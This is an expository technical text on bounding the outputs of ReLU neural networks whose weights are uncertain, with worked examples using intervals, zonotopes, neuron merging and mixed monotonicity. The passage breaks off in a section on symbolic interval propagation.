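# Bounding neural network outputs when the weights are uncertain, and judging the model by reachset conformance

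## Background: networks, sets and reachable outputs

A neural network is a function built from many arithmetic steps. Each step multiplies some numbers by stored constants (the weights), adds another constant (a bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases, and most software then treats them as exact. Neural network verification proves statements about every output a network can produce over a range of conditions, whereas testing tries only some of those conditions.

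We do not know the exact weights of some neural networks. To prove anything about such a network, we have to bound its outputs for every combination of weights that might occur. We also need some reason to believe that the assumed range of weights is wide enough.

### The network, and what can be uncertain about it

A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU network with K layers takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes

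h₀ = x

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), for k = 1, …, K

The last of these lists is the output y. Wₖ is a table of weights with one row per neuron, bₖ holds that layer's biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) define networks this way in their work on analog chips. Many designers leave the ReLU out of the last layer so that outputs can be negative.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a tiny network that is handy for testing ideas because its correct output is obvious. It has one input x, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output equal to the first neuron minus the second. If x is positive, the second neuron is zero and the output is x. If x is negative, the first neuron is zero and the output is −(−x), which is also x. So the network always returns its input.

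Verification usually deals with uncertain inputs, such as readings from a noisy sensor or a photograph in which each pixel may be off by some small amount ε. With parameter uncertainty, the weights and biases are instead known only to lie in some given set. The set of values that an uncertain quantity may take is called its uncertainty set.

Analog circuits are a common source of parameter uncertainty. The chip that Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues study represents numbers as electric currents. Wires that meet at a point add their currents, one part of the circuit blocks negative currents (which is the ReLU), and another part scales the outgoing current by a programmable weight. The scaling depends on transistors, whose gate widths, threshold voltages and oxide thicknesses vary slightly in manufacturing, so a weight programmed as 0.5 ends up only near 0.5. If the manufacturer can guarantee a hypothetical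 range of 0.48 to 0.52, that range is the uncertainty set for this weight. A finished chip's weights stay roughly constant while its inputs change, so an error in one weight affects all of the chip's computations.

Uncertain weights also make a layer's multiplication nonlinear in the unknowns, because the layer multiplies unknown activations by unknown weights instead of known numbers. An exact input avoids this only in the first layer. That layer's outputs depend on its uncertain weights, and the second layer multiplies them by uncertain weights of its own.

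### Reachable sets and enclosures

The reachable set of a network contains all outputs that it can produce for some allowed choice of input and parameters. Write X for the set of allowed inputs, Θ for the uncertainty set of the parameters, and Φ(x, θ) for the output that the network computes from input x with parameters θ. The reachable set is then

Y* = { Φ(x, θ) : x in X, θ in Θ }.

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) covers the case of fixed weights, where Θ is a single point. Under its definition of safety, which also applies when the weights are uncertain, a network is safe if and only if no reachable output lies in the unsafe region. For a classifier with one output score per class, the unsafe region is the set of outputs in which a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

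Computing Y* exactly usually takes too much computation, so most methods compute an enclosure, a set Y that contains Y* and may be larger. A method is sound if the set it computes always contains every reachable output. An enclosure's conservatism is its excess size. Soundness is easy to preserve through a deep network. If a set contains every possible value of hₖ₋₁, and the next step encloses everything layer k can produce from that set, the new set contains every possible value of hₖ. Repeating this from the input to the last layer gives an enclosure of the output without computing the true sets.

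An enclosure Y that misses the unsafe region proves safety, because the reachable set Y* lies inside Y. An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe region does not prove the network unsafe. For example, a network that returns its input, with inputs between −1 and 1, has a reachable set from −1 to 1. A sound method might return the enclosure from −1.5 to 1.5, as one of the methods below does. If outputs of 2 or more are unsafe, the enclosure misses them, which proves safety. If outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe, the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, and the network is unsafe because the input 0.9 produces an unsafe output. If the limit is 1.2, the enclosure still overlaps the unsafe region, but no allowed input reaches it. Someone who has only the enclosure can't distinguish the last two cases. They need a tighter enclosure or a specific input that produces an unsafe output.

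This happens with realistic methods as well. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) plot two enclosures of the same network's output for the same inputs. The enclosure from their own method does not intersect the unsafe region. The one from an older method is looser and overlaps it, so the older method could not have shown that the network is safe, although it is.

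Monte Carlo simulation, meaning repeated simulation with randomly drawn values, errs in the opposite direction, by missing reachable outputs. Every simulated output is reachable, so one simulated failure proves that failure is possible, but even a million successes don't rule it out, because the outputs between the samples remain unexamined. The two approaches work well together. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), the developers of CORA, a set-based toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, describe running random simulations first, to look for violations with little computation, and then computing reachable sets, because simulations can't prove that there are no violations.

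Soundness on a computer also differs slightly from soundness on paper, because the proofs assume real numbers and computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, acknowledge that an output extremely close to the edge of the unsafe region may fall on either side of it, depending on numerical details. The organisers fixed one software version to make such cases at least reproducible. Rounding hardly matters for outputs well away from the edge.

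### Intervals and zonotopes

A computer can only store a set that has a finite description. The simplest description is an interval for each coordinate, given by a lower and an upper bound. In several dimensions, these intervals form a box. Computing a box that contains a layer's outputs takes little work. A neuron's weighted sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and each input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. Swapping the bounds gives the smallest sum. Applying ReLU to both sums gives the bounds on the neuron's output.

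Intervals take little computation because they don't record how coordinates depend on each other. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let one neuron compute x + 2 and another x + 3, and let the output be the second minus the first, which is always 1. The neurons have the intervals [1, 3] and [2, 4]. Interval arithmetic has to allow for the second being 2 while the first is 3, or 4 while the first is 1, so it returns [−1, 3].

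Zonotopes keep track of such dependence. A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of fixed vectors g₁, g₂, …, called generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1:

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

Each factor βᵢ, called a noise symbol, represents one source of uncertainty. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a line segment, a parallelogram or a polygon with more sides that looks the same after half a turn. The pair (x + 2, x + 3) from the example is a zonotope with centre (2, 3), a single generator (1, 1) and noise symbol x. Both coordinates share that symbol, so subtracting the first from the second cancels it and leaves exactly 1.

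Verifying a network with fixed weights requires only three operations on zonotopes, and Koller and colleagues give the formulas. An affine map, the linear half of a layer, multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b. It turns the centre c into Wc + b and each generator gᵢ into Wgᵢ, and the result is exact.

Adding a box to a zonotope gives all sums of a point in the zonotope and a point in the box. If the box runs from a to d, the centre moves by (a + d)/2, and each coordinate gets a new generator along its own axis, whose length is half the box's width in that coordinate, (d − a)/2. This is also exact, but it adds one noise symbol per coordinate.

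The smallest box containing the zonotope runs from cᵢ − rᵢ to cᵢ + rᵢ in coordinate i, where rᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' i-th entries. Each bound is reached when every noise symbol takes its worst value for that bound. For the pair above, this recovers the intervals [1, 3] and [2, 4]. The box loses the dependence between coordinates, so methods use it to read off bounds but continue computing with the zonotope.

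### Enclosing one ReLU

The nonlinear half of a layer loses accuracy because ReLU can turn a zonotope into a shape that is not a zonotope. The remedy handles one neuron at a time, starting with the smallest interval [l, u] that contains the neuron's input z. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves the input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, the output is zero. Both cases are exact. The remaining neurons have l < 0 < u, so their input may have either sign.

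For these, Koller and colleagues replace ReLU by a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the average slope of ReLU over the interval:

s = u/(u − l).

The error of this replacement is ReLU(z) − sz. It consists of two straight pieces that meet at z = 0, so its extremes must lie at l, 0 or u. At z = 0 the error is 0. At z = l it is 0 − sl = −sl, a positive number because l is negative. At z = u it is u − su, which works out to −sl as well. The error therefore always lies between 0 and −sl, and adding the box [0, −sl] to the line makes the result sound. By the rule for adding a box, the centre moves up by half the width and a new noise symbol β with the same size appears:

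ReLU(z) lies in sz − sl/2 + (−sl/2)β, with β between −1 and 1.

With l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 3/4, and the offset and the new generator are both 3/8. At z = 3 the formula gives a range of 2.25 to 3, and the true value, 3, is at the upper end. At z = −1 the range is −0.75 to 0, and the true value, 0, is again at the upper end. At z = 0 the range is 0 to 0.75, and the true value, 0, is at the lower end.

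In the plane of z and the output, the enclosure is a parallelogram with area −lu. The tightest convex region around the bent line is a triangle with half that area. The excess area is therefore largest when the neuron's input range extends far on both sides of zero, and it vanishes as either end approaches zero. Each such neuron also adds its own noise symbol, and the errors accumulate through the layers. Koller and colleagues use the same method for the hyperbolic tangent and the logistic sigmoid, which are smooth, changing only the points at which they check for the largest error.

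The network that returns its input shows the effect. With x between −1 and 1, both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is 1/2 and the offset and new generator are 1/4. The first neuron becomes x/2 + 1/4 + β₁/4 and the second −x/2 + 1/4 + β₂/4. Their difference is x + β₁/4 − β₂/4. The method correctly finds that the output follows x, but it treats the two approximation errors as independent, so they can't cancel. The enclosure runs from −1.5 to 1.5.

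Interval arithmetic does better here. It puts both neurons in [0, 1] and their difference in [−1, 1], which is exact. Zonotopes preserve dependence between neurons, while interval bounds on a ReLU output never go below zero, and which property matters more depends on the network. A tool can compute both and keep the tighter bounds, since the reachable set lies inside both sets.

The affine map above requires a known matrix W. When the weights are uncertain, W is itself a set, and the layer multiplies noise symbols together. A zonotope cannot represent such products, so a method can either enclose them in something simpler or use a richer family of sets, such as polynomial zonotopes, which allow them.

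### Why not compute the exact set?

One way to remove conservatism is to split the problem into pieces on which every ReLU is linear. For the small network, we can split the input range at zero into [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. On each piece, one hidden neuron is zero and the other is linear, so the zonotope calculation is exact. The union of the two results is the true set, from −1 to 1.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially, because each ReLU can be on or off and every split can double the count. Xiang and colleagues compute exact reachable sets this way, as unions of polyhedra (regions with flat sides), and a single layer of n ReLUs can need 2ⁿ of them. Katz and colleagues point out that naive splitting over a whole network has the same worst case. They worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, so naive splitting could produce 2³⁰⁰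 cases per network, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their solver, Reluplex, avoided this for several properties by splitting on a neuron only when necessary. They proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

No verification method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks with fixed weights is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Here a solution is an input that leads to a bad output, and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Every known method for solving an NP-hard problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers doubt that any method can avoid this.

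The ReLUs make the problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that with purely linear neurons the question reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. In the notes' hardness proof, any linear neuron can be replaced with a pair of ReLUs because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), the identity also used in the small network above.

Narrow networks can also be hard to verify. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), earlier hardness proofs needed wide networks because they used one neuron for every true-or-false variable in a logic puzzle. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verifying networks with only four neurons per layer is NP-complete if the networks can be deep.

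The general problem is at least as hard with uncertain weights as with fixed ones, because a fixed weight is an uncertain weight whose uncertainty set has one member. The difficulty of training suggests it may be harder. Training a ReLU network, where the weights are the unknowns, is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ, a class that contains NP and concerns whether systems of polynomial equations and inequalities have real solutions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) attributes this extra hardness to the multiplication of parameters by activations. But training is a different task from verification over a small range of weights, so this evidence is only suggestive.

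None of these results applies to enclosures, because an enclosure need not be exact. The zonotope method runs in polynomial time but sometimes returns no verdict.

### What the standard tools take for granted

The main public test of verification tools is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem instance as a property, a network and a time limit, and the 2026 rules use the same definition. The property sets conditions on the inputs and outputs. The weights are fixed, because the network file stores them as plain numbers. In principle, an uncertain weight could be treated as an extra input, but the network would then have to multiply its own inputs, which an ordinary ReLU network can't do exactly.

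The tools are now strong on these terms, even though the problem is NP-hard. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 results the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with selective splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The organisers and participants choose the instances, and each has a time limit, so the score doesn't mean that the tool could settle 94% of the networks people care about.

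A sister competition, ARCH-COMP, tests neural networks that control physical systems. These networks are also supplied already trained. In the benchmarks of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the uncertain quantities include the starting positions of two cars and a small bounded disturbance to a vehicle's acceleration.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) also observe in *NNV3* that most earlier work fixes the weights and varies only the input. ModelStar, a component of their own tool, accepts an interval for each weight and can handle uncertain inputs at the same time. They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, letting all weights in one layer shift by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range. ModelStar proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other images remained undecided under both methods. The computation required grows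 quickly when the uncertain layers are wide or numerous, and so far ModelStar covers only continuous changes to the weights, not the rounding that a digital chip performs while it runs. Few others have worked with uncertain weights, though Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues used CORA to propagate whole sets of weights through their chip models.

A proof about a network with uncertain weights covers only the weights in the assumed uncertainty set. If the set allows a weight between 0.48 and 0.52 and the factory ships a chip where it is 0.55, the proof does not cover that chip, even though the computation was sound. A very wide set would include such chips, but the enclosure of possible outputs grows with the set until it touches every unsafe region and can no longer prove safety. Anyone relying on such a model therefore needs to know which outputs are possible given the uncertainty set, and whether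 the set itself is right.

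## A three-neuron network with interval weights, worked by hand

Uncertain weights need only a small change to the interval method. When a weight is a fixed number, its sign decides which end of the input's interval gives the largest product. When the weight w lies anywhere in [a, b] and the input x anywhere in [c, d], we need the extremes over both. For any fixed x, the product w·x is a straight-line function of w, so its extremes lie at w = a and w = b. At each of those weights the product is a straight-line function of x, with its extremes at c and d. So it is enough to compute the four corner products:

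w·x lies in [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].

For w in [−1, 2] and x in [−3, 4], the products of the endpoints are 3, −4, −6 and 8, so w·x lies in [−6, 8].

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply this rule to whole layers. A neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b and then ReLU(z). Its bounds are

l = (sum over j of the smallest corner product of wⱼ and xⱼ) + (lower end of b)

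u = (sum over j of the largest corner product of wⱼ and xⱼ) + (upper end of b)

ReLU(z) lies in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

The last line holds because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and it also holds for any other activation function with that property. The resulting intervals are the inputs to the next layer.

The rule is simpler when the layer's input is an exact number. The upper bound then uses the upper end of the weight's interval if the input is positive and the lower end if it is negative. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) use this version in *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*. They repair a prosthetic ankle's neural network controller by changing the weights of one layer within set limits, and their solver needs bounds on every later neuron that hold for any change within those limits.

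Interval weights also add little computation. According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), interval operations take at most four times as long as ordinary ones. The paper uses intervals to bound what a network could have learned if someone had tampered with part of its training data. The weights start as exact numbers, and their intervals widen with every training step.

### The interval calculation

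The example has one input, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with x in [1, 2]:

h₁ = ReLU(w₁x), with w₁ in [0.9, 1.1]

h₂ = ReLU(w₂x − 1), with w₂ in [0.4, 0.6]

y = h₁ − h₂

Both w₁ and x are positive, so the smallest value of w₁x is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the largest is 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so h₁ lies in [0.9, 2.2]. For the other neuron, w₂x lies in [0.4, 1.2]. Subtracting 1 gives [−0.6, 0.2], and ReLU turns this into [0, 0.2]. The interval method subtracts this interval from the one for h₁, which puts y in [0.9 − 0.2, 2.2 − 0] = [0.7, 2.2].

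This network is small enough that we can also find the true range. For every x, the output is smallest when w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.6. With those weights, h₂ stays at zero until x reaches 5/3, so y rises from 0.9 at x = 1 to 1.5 at x = 5/3, then more slowly to 1.6 at x = 2. The minimum is therefore 0.9, and the maximum is 2.2, at x = 2 with w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 0.4. The true range is [0.9, 2.2], so the interval method's lower bound is too low by 0.2.

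To get y = 0.7, the network would need h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.2 at the same time. But h₁ is 0.9 only when x = 1, and h₂ is 0.2 only when x = 2. Both neurons receive the same x, and the two intervals don't record this. This loss of information is called the dependency problem, and it also occurred with exact weights in the background section.

The weights don't cause this problem here, because each appears only once. If we knew that x = 2, the interval method would give the exact range, [1.6, 2.2]. An exact input helps less in a deeper network, because a hidden neuron with uncertain weights usually feeds several neurons in the next layer. Those neurons then share an uncertain value, just as h₁ and h₂ share x. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, point out that chained computations amplify the problem, so it is worst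 in deep networks.

### The same network with zonotopes

Zonotopes are an obvious remedy, since they record which quantities share a source of uncertainty. Each of the three uncertain quantities gets its own noise symbol:

x = 1.5 + 0.5β₁

w₁ = 1 + 0.1β₂

w₂ = 0.5 + 0.1β₃

Multiplying out the first product gives

w₁x = 1.5 + 0.5β₁ + 0.15β₂ + 0.05β₁β₂.

The last term is a product of two noise symbols, which a zonotope cannot represent. Since β₁β₂ lies between −1 and 1, we can replace it with a new symbol β₄ that ranges freely over that interval. This is sound, but it loses the dependence of β₄ on β₁ and β₂. The zonotope now allows β₁ = β₂ = β₄ = −1, although β₁β₂ would then be 1. As a result, w₁x gets the range [0.8, 2.2] instead of [0.9, 2.2].

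If w and x are both positive and their intervals have half-widths r and s, this replacement makes the lower bound too low by 2rs and leaves the upper bound exact. Here the error is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. Because the error is proportional to the product of the half-widths, halving both cuts it to a quarter. A polynomial zonotope avoids the error by keeping the term β₁β₂.

The other neuron has the same problem. With a new symbol β₅ in place of β₁β₃,

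w₂x − 1 = −0.25 + 0.25β₁ + 0.15β₃ + 0.05β₅,

which lies in [−0.7, 0.2]. This interval contains zero, so the ReLU needs the straight-line enclosure from the background section. Its slope is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222, and it adds an offset of about 0.078 and another new symbol, β₆, of the same size. To three decimals,

h₂ = 0.022 + 0.056β₁ + 0.033β₃ + 0.011β₅ + 0.078β₆.

Subtracting this from h₁ gives

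y = 1.478 + 0.444β₁ + 0.15β₂ − 0.033β₃ + 0.05β₄ − 0.011β₅ − 0.078β₆.

The sizes of the generators add up to 0.767, so y lies in about [0.71, 2.24].

Because the zonotope kept track of the shared x, part of the uncertainty in h₁ cancelled against the same uncertainty in h₂ during the subtraction, and the coefficient of β₁ fell from 0.5 to 0.444. But replacing the products and enclosing the ReLU added enough uncertainty to offset nearly all of that gain. The zonotope's lower bound is slightly better than the interval method's 0.7, and its upper bound is slightly worse than the interval method's 2.2.

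Intersecting the two results gives about [0.71, 2.2], which is still sound and slightly tighter than either alone. Combining the methods earlier works better. We know from the interval calculation that the input to the second ReLU lies in [−0.6, 0.2], so we can use those bounds to choose the straight line in the zonotope calculation. This gives [0.725, 2.25] for y, and intersecting that with the interval result gives [0.725, 2.2].

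### Two ways to get closer

Wicker and colleagues also propose bounding each product by a formula that is linear in the weight and the input. Since w₁ is at least 0.9 and x is at least 1, the product (w₁ − 0.9)(x − 1) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on w₁x, and the same trick with (0.6 − w₂)(x − 1) gives an upper bound on w₂x:

w₁x ≥ 0.9x + w₁ − 0.9

w₂x ≤ 0.6x + w₂ − 0.6

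For z between −0.6 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.25(z + 0.6), which meets it at both ends. Putting w₂x − 1 in place of z gives h₂ ≤ 0.15x + 0.25w₂ − 0.25, and therefore

y ≥ 0.75x + w₁ − 0.25w₂ − 0.65.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.6, where it is 0.85. The upper bound is still 2.2, because h₂ is never negative. The result, [0.85, 2.2], is much closer to the true range than any of the intervals above. This method subtracts the two terms in x before substituting any bounds, as the zonotope does. Unlike the zonotope, it can use different slopes for its upper and lower bounds.

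The gain from linear bounds was smaller in Wicker and colleagues' experiments on Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have probability distributions. They drew sets of weights, put a box around each, and checked whether every network in the box was safe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe. They tested four properties of a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Linear bounds raised the guaranteed probability from 0.974 to 0.980 for one property and from 0.970 to 0.987 for another, and made no difference for the other two. Linear bounds took about five times as long as intervals.

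The other way is to split the input range. For x in [1, 1.5], the interval method gives w₂x − 1 ≤ 0, so h₂ = 0 and y lies in [0.9, 1.65]. For x in [1.5, 2], it gives y in [1.15, 2.2]. The union of the two intervals is [0.9, 2.2], which is the true range. Splitting works because x is the only quantity the two neurons share, and it varies half as much in each piece. Kern and colleagues split inputs this way, and their method is intended for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ boxes, and in a deeper network the weight ranges might have to be split too.

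### Interval weights as a way to shrink a network

Interval weights predate most work on neural network verification. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, cite papers from 1998, 2000 and 2004 that mostly used them to represent uncertainty and defined the outputs by interval arithmetic. In regression, a network with interval weights predicts a band instead of a single curve. Wider weight intervals give a wider band, which covers more of the data.

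Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, introduce interval weights for a different reason, to make a large network with exact weights small enough for a solver. They merge groups of neurons. Each merged neuron replaces several neurons with different weights, so its weights are intervals that cover all of the originals. They call the result an interval neural network. If all of its outputs are safe, then all of the original network's outputs are safe too.

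When we merge neurons, we have to scale up their outgoing weights. Suppose an input feeds two hidden neurons with weight 1, and both feed the output with weight 1. An input of 1 gives an output of 2. If we merge the hidden neurons and keep all the weights at 1, the output is only 1. The merged neuron replaces two, so its outgoing weight has to double. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal therefore take the smallest interval that contains all the weights between two groups and multiply it by the number of neurons in the sending group. If two neurons send to two others with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, the merged weight is 2 × [7, 11] = [14, 22]. For biases, they take the smallest interval without multiplying it.

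Their proof that nothing gets lost relies on averages. If n neurons have values v₁, …, vₙ with average v̄ and outgoing weights w₁, …, wₙ, then

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ = w·v̄ for some w between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest.

A merged neuron that takes the average value can reproduce the original weighted sum if none of the values are negative. The paper states this for all real numbers, but it fails for values 1 and −1 with weights 1 and 0. The sum is then 1 but the average is 0, and no weight turns 0 into 1. The theorem still holds because the paper merges only hidden neurons, whose values are never negative after a ReLU.

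Merging neurons can lose a lot of precision, as it does in the three-neuron network. Merging h₁ and h₂ gives a single neuron with an incoming weight in [0.4, 1.1] and a bias in [−1, 0]. The outgoing weights were 1 and −1, so the new one lies in 2 × [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. The merged neuron takes values up to 2.2, so the output range grows from [0.9, 2.2] to [−4.4, 4.4]. The new range is sound, but it is nearly useless because we merged a neuron that raises the output with one that lowers it.

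Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal find the output range of the smaller network using mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron, a variable that is 0 or 1 indicates whether its ReLU is on. An uncertain weight would normally make the constraints nonlinear, but if the incoming values are not negative, a neuron's sum lies between the sum with all weights at their lower ends and the sum with all weights at their upper ends, and both are linear. For a negative input, the ends would have to swap. All neurons share one x in these constraints, which avoids the dependency problem. On the original three-neuron network, the constraints give exactly [0.9, 2.2]. The worst-case solving time is exponential, so Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal merge neurons before calling the solver.

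Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which has 300 hidden neurons. They merged these into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons, using 30 random groupings for each number. As the number of merged neurons grew, the upper bound on the output fell steeply over the first few steps, while the solving time rose sharply. Without merging, the solver never returned an answer. The choice of groups also mattered a great deal, and with 2 merged neurons it changed the upper bound by a factor of two. The lower bound was always 0, which the ReLU on the output guarantees anyway. The experiments show a trade-off between time and precision. The paper compares its abstractions only with one another, so the results don't show that merging beats running intervals or zonotopes on the full network.

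Others have looked for better groupings than random ones. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a related method that merges neurons and can later split the groups to recover accuracy. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), implemented in CORA, the toolbox from Munich, merges neurons that have similar bounds for the given inputs. It puts intervals on the biases to cover the merging error.

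Sotoudeh and Thakur generalise the merging itself to allow sets of weights other than boxes, but they report no experiments. In their main example, the input feeds two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and the outputs are the sum of the two neurons, the first neuron alone and the second neuron alone. After merging, the outgoing weights are (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) or any mixture of the two. A box around these also contains (2, 2, 2), for which the first output is no longer the sum of the other two. An octagon, which can also bound the sum or difference of any two weights, excludes (2, 2, 2). The dependency problem therefore affects weights as well as neurons, and a richer set can reduce it but requires more computation.

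Sotoudeh and Thakur also prove that merging is safe if the activation function is continuous and never negative. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, fails the second condition. With a factor of 0.5 and an input of 1, the hidden neurons in the same example have the values 1 and −0.5, so the outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged network can't produce these outputs, because it has only one hidden value and its outgoing weights are never negative, so its outputs can't have opposite signs. To fix this, they shift the activation function up until it is never negative on the inputs of interest, then cancel the shift in the next layer. This takes at most one extra neuron per layer.

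## Bounding whole families of networks by mixed monotonicity

We found the exact range of the three-neuron network by noticing that its output rises with one weight and falls with the other. Mixed monotonicity generalizes this approach. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) uses it to bound the outputs of a network whose inputs, weights and biases all lie in intervals. The weight and bias intervals define a family of networks, one for each allowed choice of weights and biases.

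### Bounds from the derivative

If a function's derivative with respect to some variable is never negative, the function can't decrease as that variable increases, so its minimum is at the lower end of the variable's interval and its maximum is at the upper end. If the derivative is never positive, these ends are reversed. When no derivative changes sign over the box of allowed values, the minimum and maximum lie at two opposite corners of the box. Evaluating the function at those two corners gives its exact range, however many variables there are.

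If a derivative can have either sign, the bounds need a correction. Suppose the derivative of f with respect to z lies between −p and q, where both are positive and p is the smaller. Then f + pz never falls as z rises. Since f is this function minus pz, subtracting the largest value of pz from the smallest value of f + pz gives a lower bound on f. We therefore evaluate f at the two corners as if it always rose with z, then move both bounds outwards by p times the width of z's interval. If q is the smaller, we treat f as falling and use q instead. Functions that can be split into a rising part and a falling part like this are called mixed-monotone.

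For f = w·x with w in [−0.5, 1] and x in [1, 2], the derivative with respect to w is x, which is always positive. The derivative with respect to x is w, which can be as low as −0.5, so p = 0.5. f is −0.5 at the lower corner (w = −0.5, x = 1) and 2 at the upper corner (w = 1, x = 2). The interval of x has width 1, so the correction is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Subtracting it from the lower value and adding it to the upper value gives [−1, 2.5]. The true range is [−1, 2], since the products at the four corners are −0.5, −1, 1 and 2.

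No other way of writing w·x as one rising function minus another would give a narrower interval. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, prove that any interval found this way is at least as wide as the function's total variation, the greatest total distance the function can move up and down while its variables only increase. Starting from w = −0.5 and x = 1, raising x to 2 takes the function from −0.5 down to −1, and raising w to 1 then takes it up to 2. The total distance is 3.5, the same as the width of [−1, 2.5].

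Interval arithmetic is therefore better for a single product whose weight can change sign, but mixed monotonicity is better on the three-neuron network. That network's output is ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x − 1), with x in [1, 2], w₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and w₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The output never decreases as w₁ increases, and never increases as w₂ increases. Its derivative with respect to x is w₁ when the second neuron is off and w₁ − w₂ when it is on, so the derivative is at least 0.3. No derivative changes sign, so the two corners give the exact range, [0.9, 2.2]. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of 0.7, and the linear bounds gave 0.85. Mixed monotonicity avoids the dependency problem here because it runs the network itself at each corner, so both neurons receive the same x.

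### From one function to a whole network

To use this rule on a network, we need bounds on its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to every input, weight and bias. Meyer's algorithm computes these bounds layer by layer, in three steps.

The first step bounds the slope of each activation function. Interval arithmetic gives an interval for the neuron's weighted sum. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if that interval is positive, 0 if it is negative, and anywhere in [0, 1] if it contains zero. The method also works for other activation functions whose slope falls to a minimum, rises to a maximum and falls again, or follows only part of this pattern. The smallest and largest slopes on an interval are then at its ends, unless the interval contains the point where the slope is lowest or highest overall. SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is one such function. It dips slightly below zero before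 it rises, and its slope is lowest at about x = −2.4 and highest at about x = 2.4. Most verification tools can't handle SiLU because they only work with activation functions that never fall.

The second step uses the chain rule. The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to one of its own weights is the activation that the weight multiplies, and with respect to its bias it is 1. For anything in an earlier layer, the algorithm multiplies the previous layer's derivatives by the current weights and adds the products. It then multiplies all of these derivatives by the slope of the activation function. Since these quantities are all intervals, the results are too.

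The third step applies the corner rule. We could treat everything from the input to the current layer as one function, or start from the intervals already computed for some earlier layer. Meyer's algorithm tries every starting layer, intersects the results, and uses the intersection for the next layer.

In the three-neuron network, starting from the output layer gives the interval result again, so the intersection is the exact range found by starting from the input. In deeper networks, starting from the input isn't always best, because the derivative bounds come from long chains of interval products. These bounds widen with every layer, so more of them contain zero and the corrections grow. Starting at a later layer keeps the derivative bounds narrower but loses the dependence between the neurons at that layer.

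### Symbolic formulas with uncertain weights

Meyer found no existing method to compare with, so he adapted error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), which the verification tools Neurify and VeriNet use for networks with fixed weights. ESIP describes each neuron by a linear formula in the network's inputs. A weighted sum of these formulas is also linear. At an activation function, ESIP draws one line below the function and one above it, passes the formula through the lower line, and records the largest gap between the lines as an error term. Because the formulas still contain the inputs, shared inputs can cancel, as in a zonotope. Each formula needs only one coefficient per input and a constant, however deep the network is.

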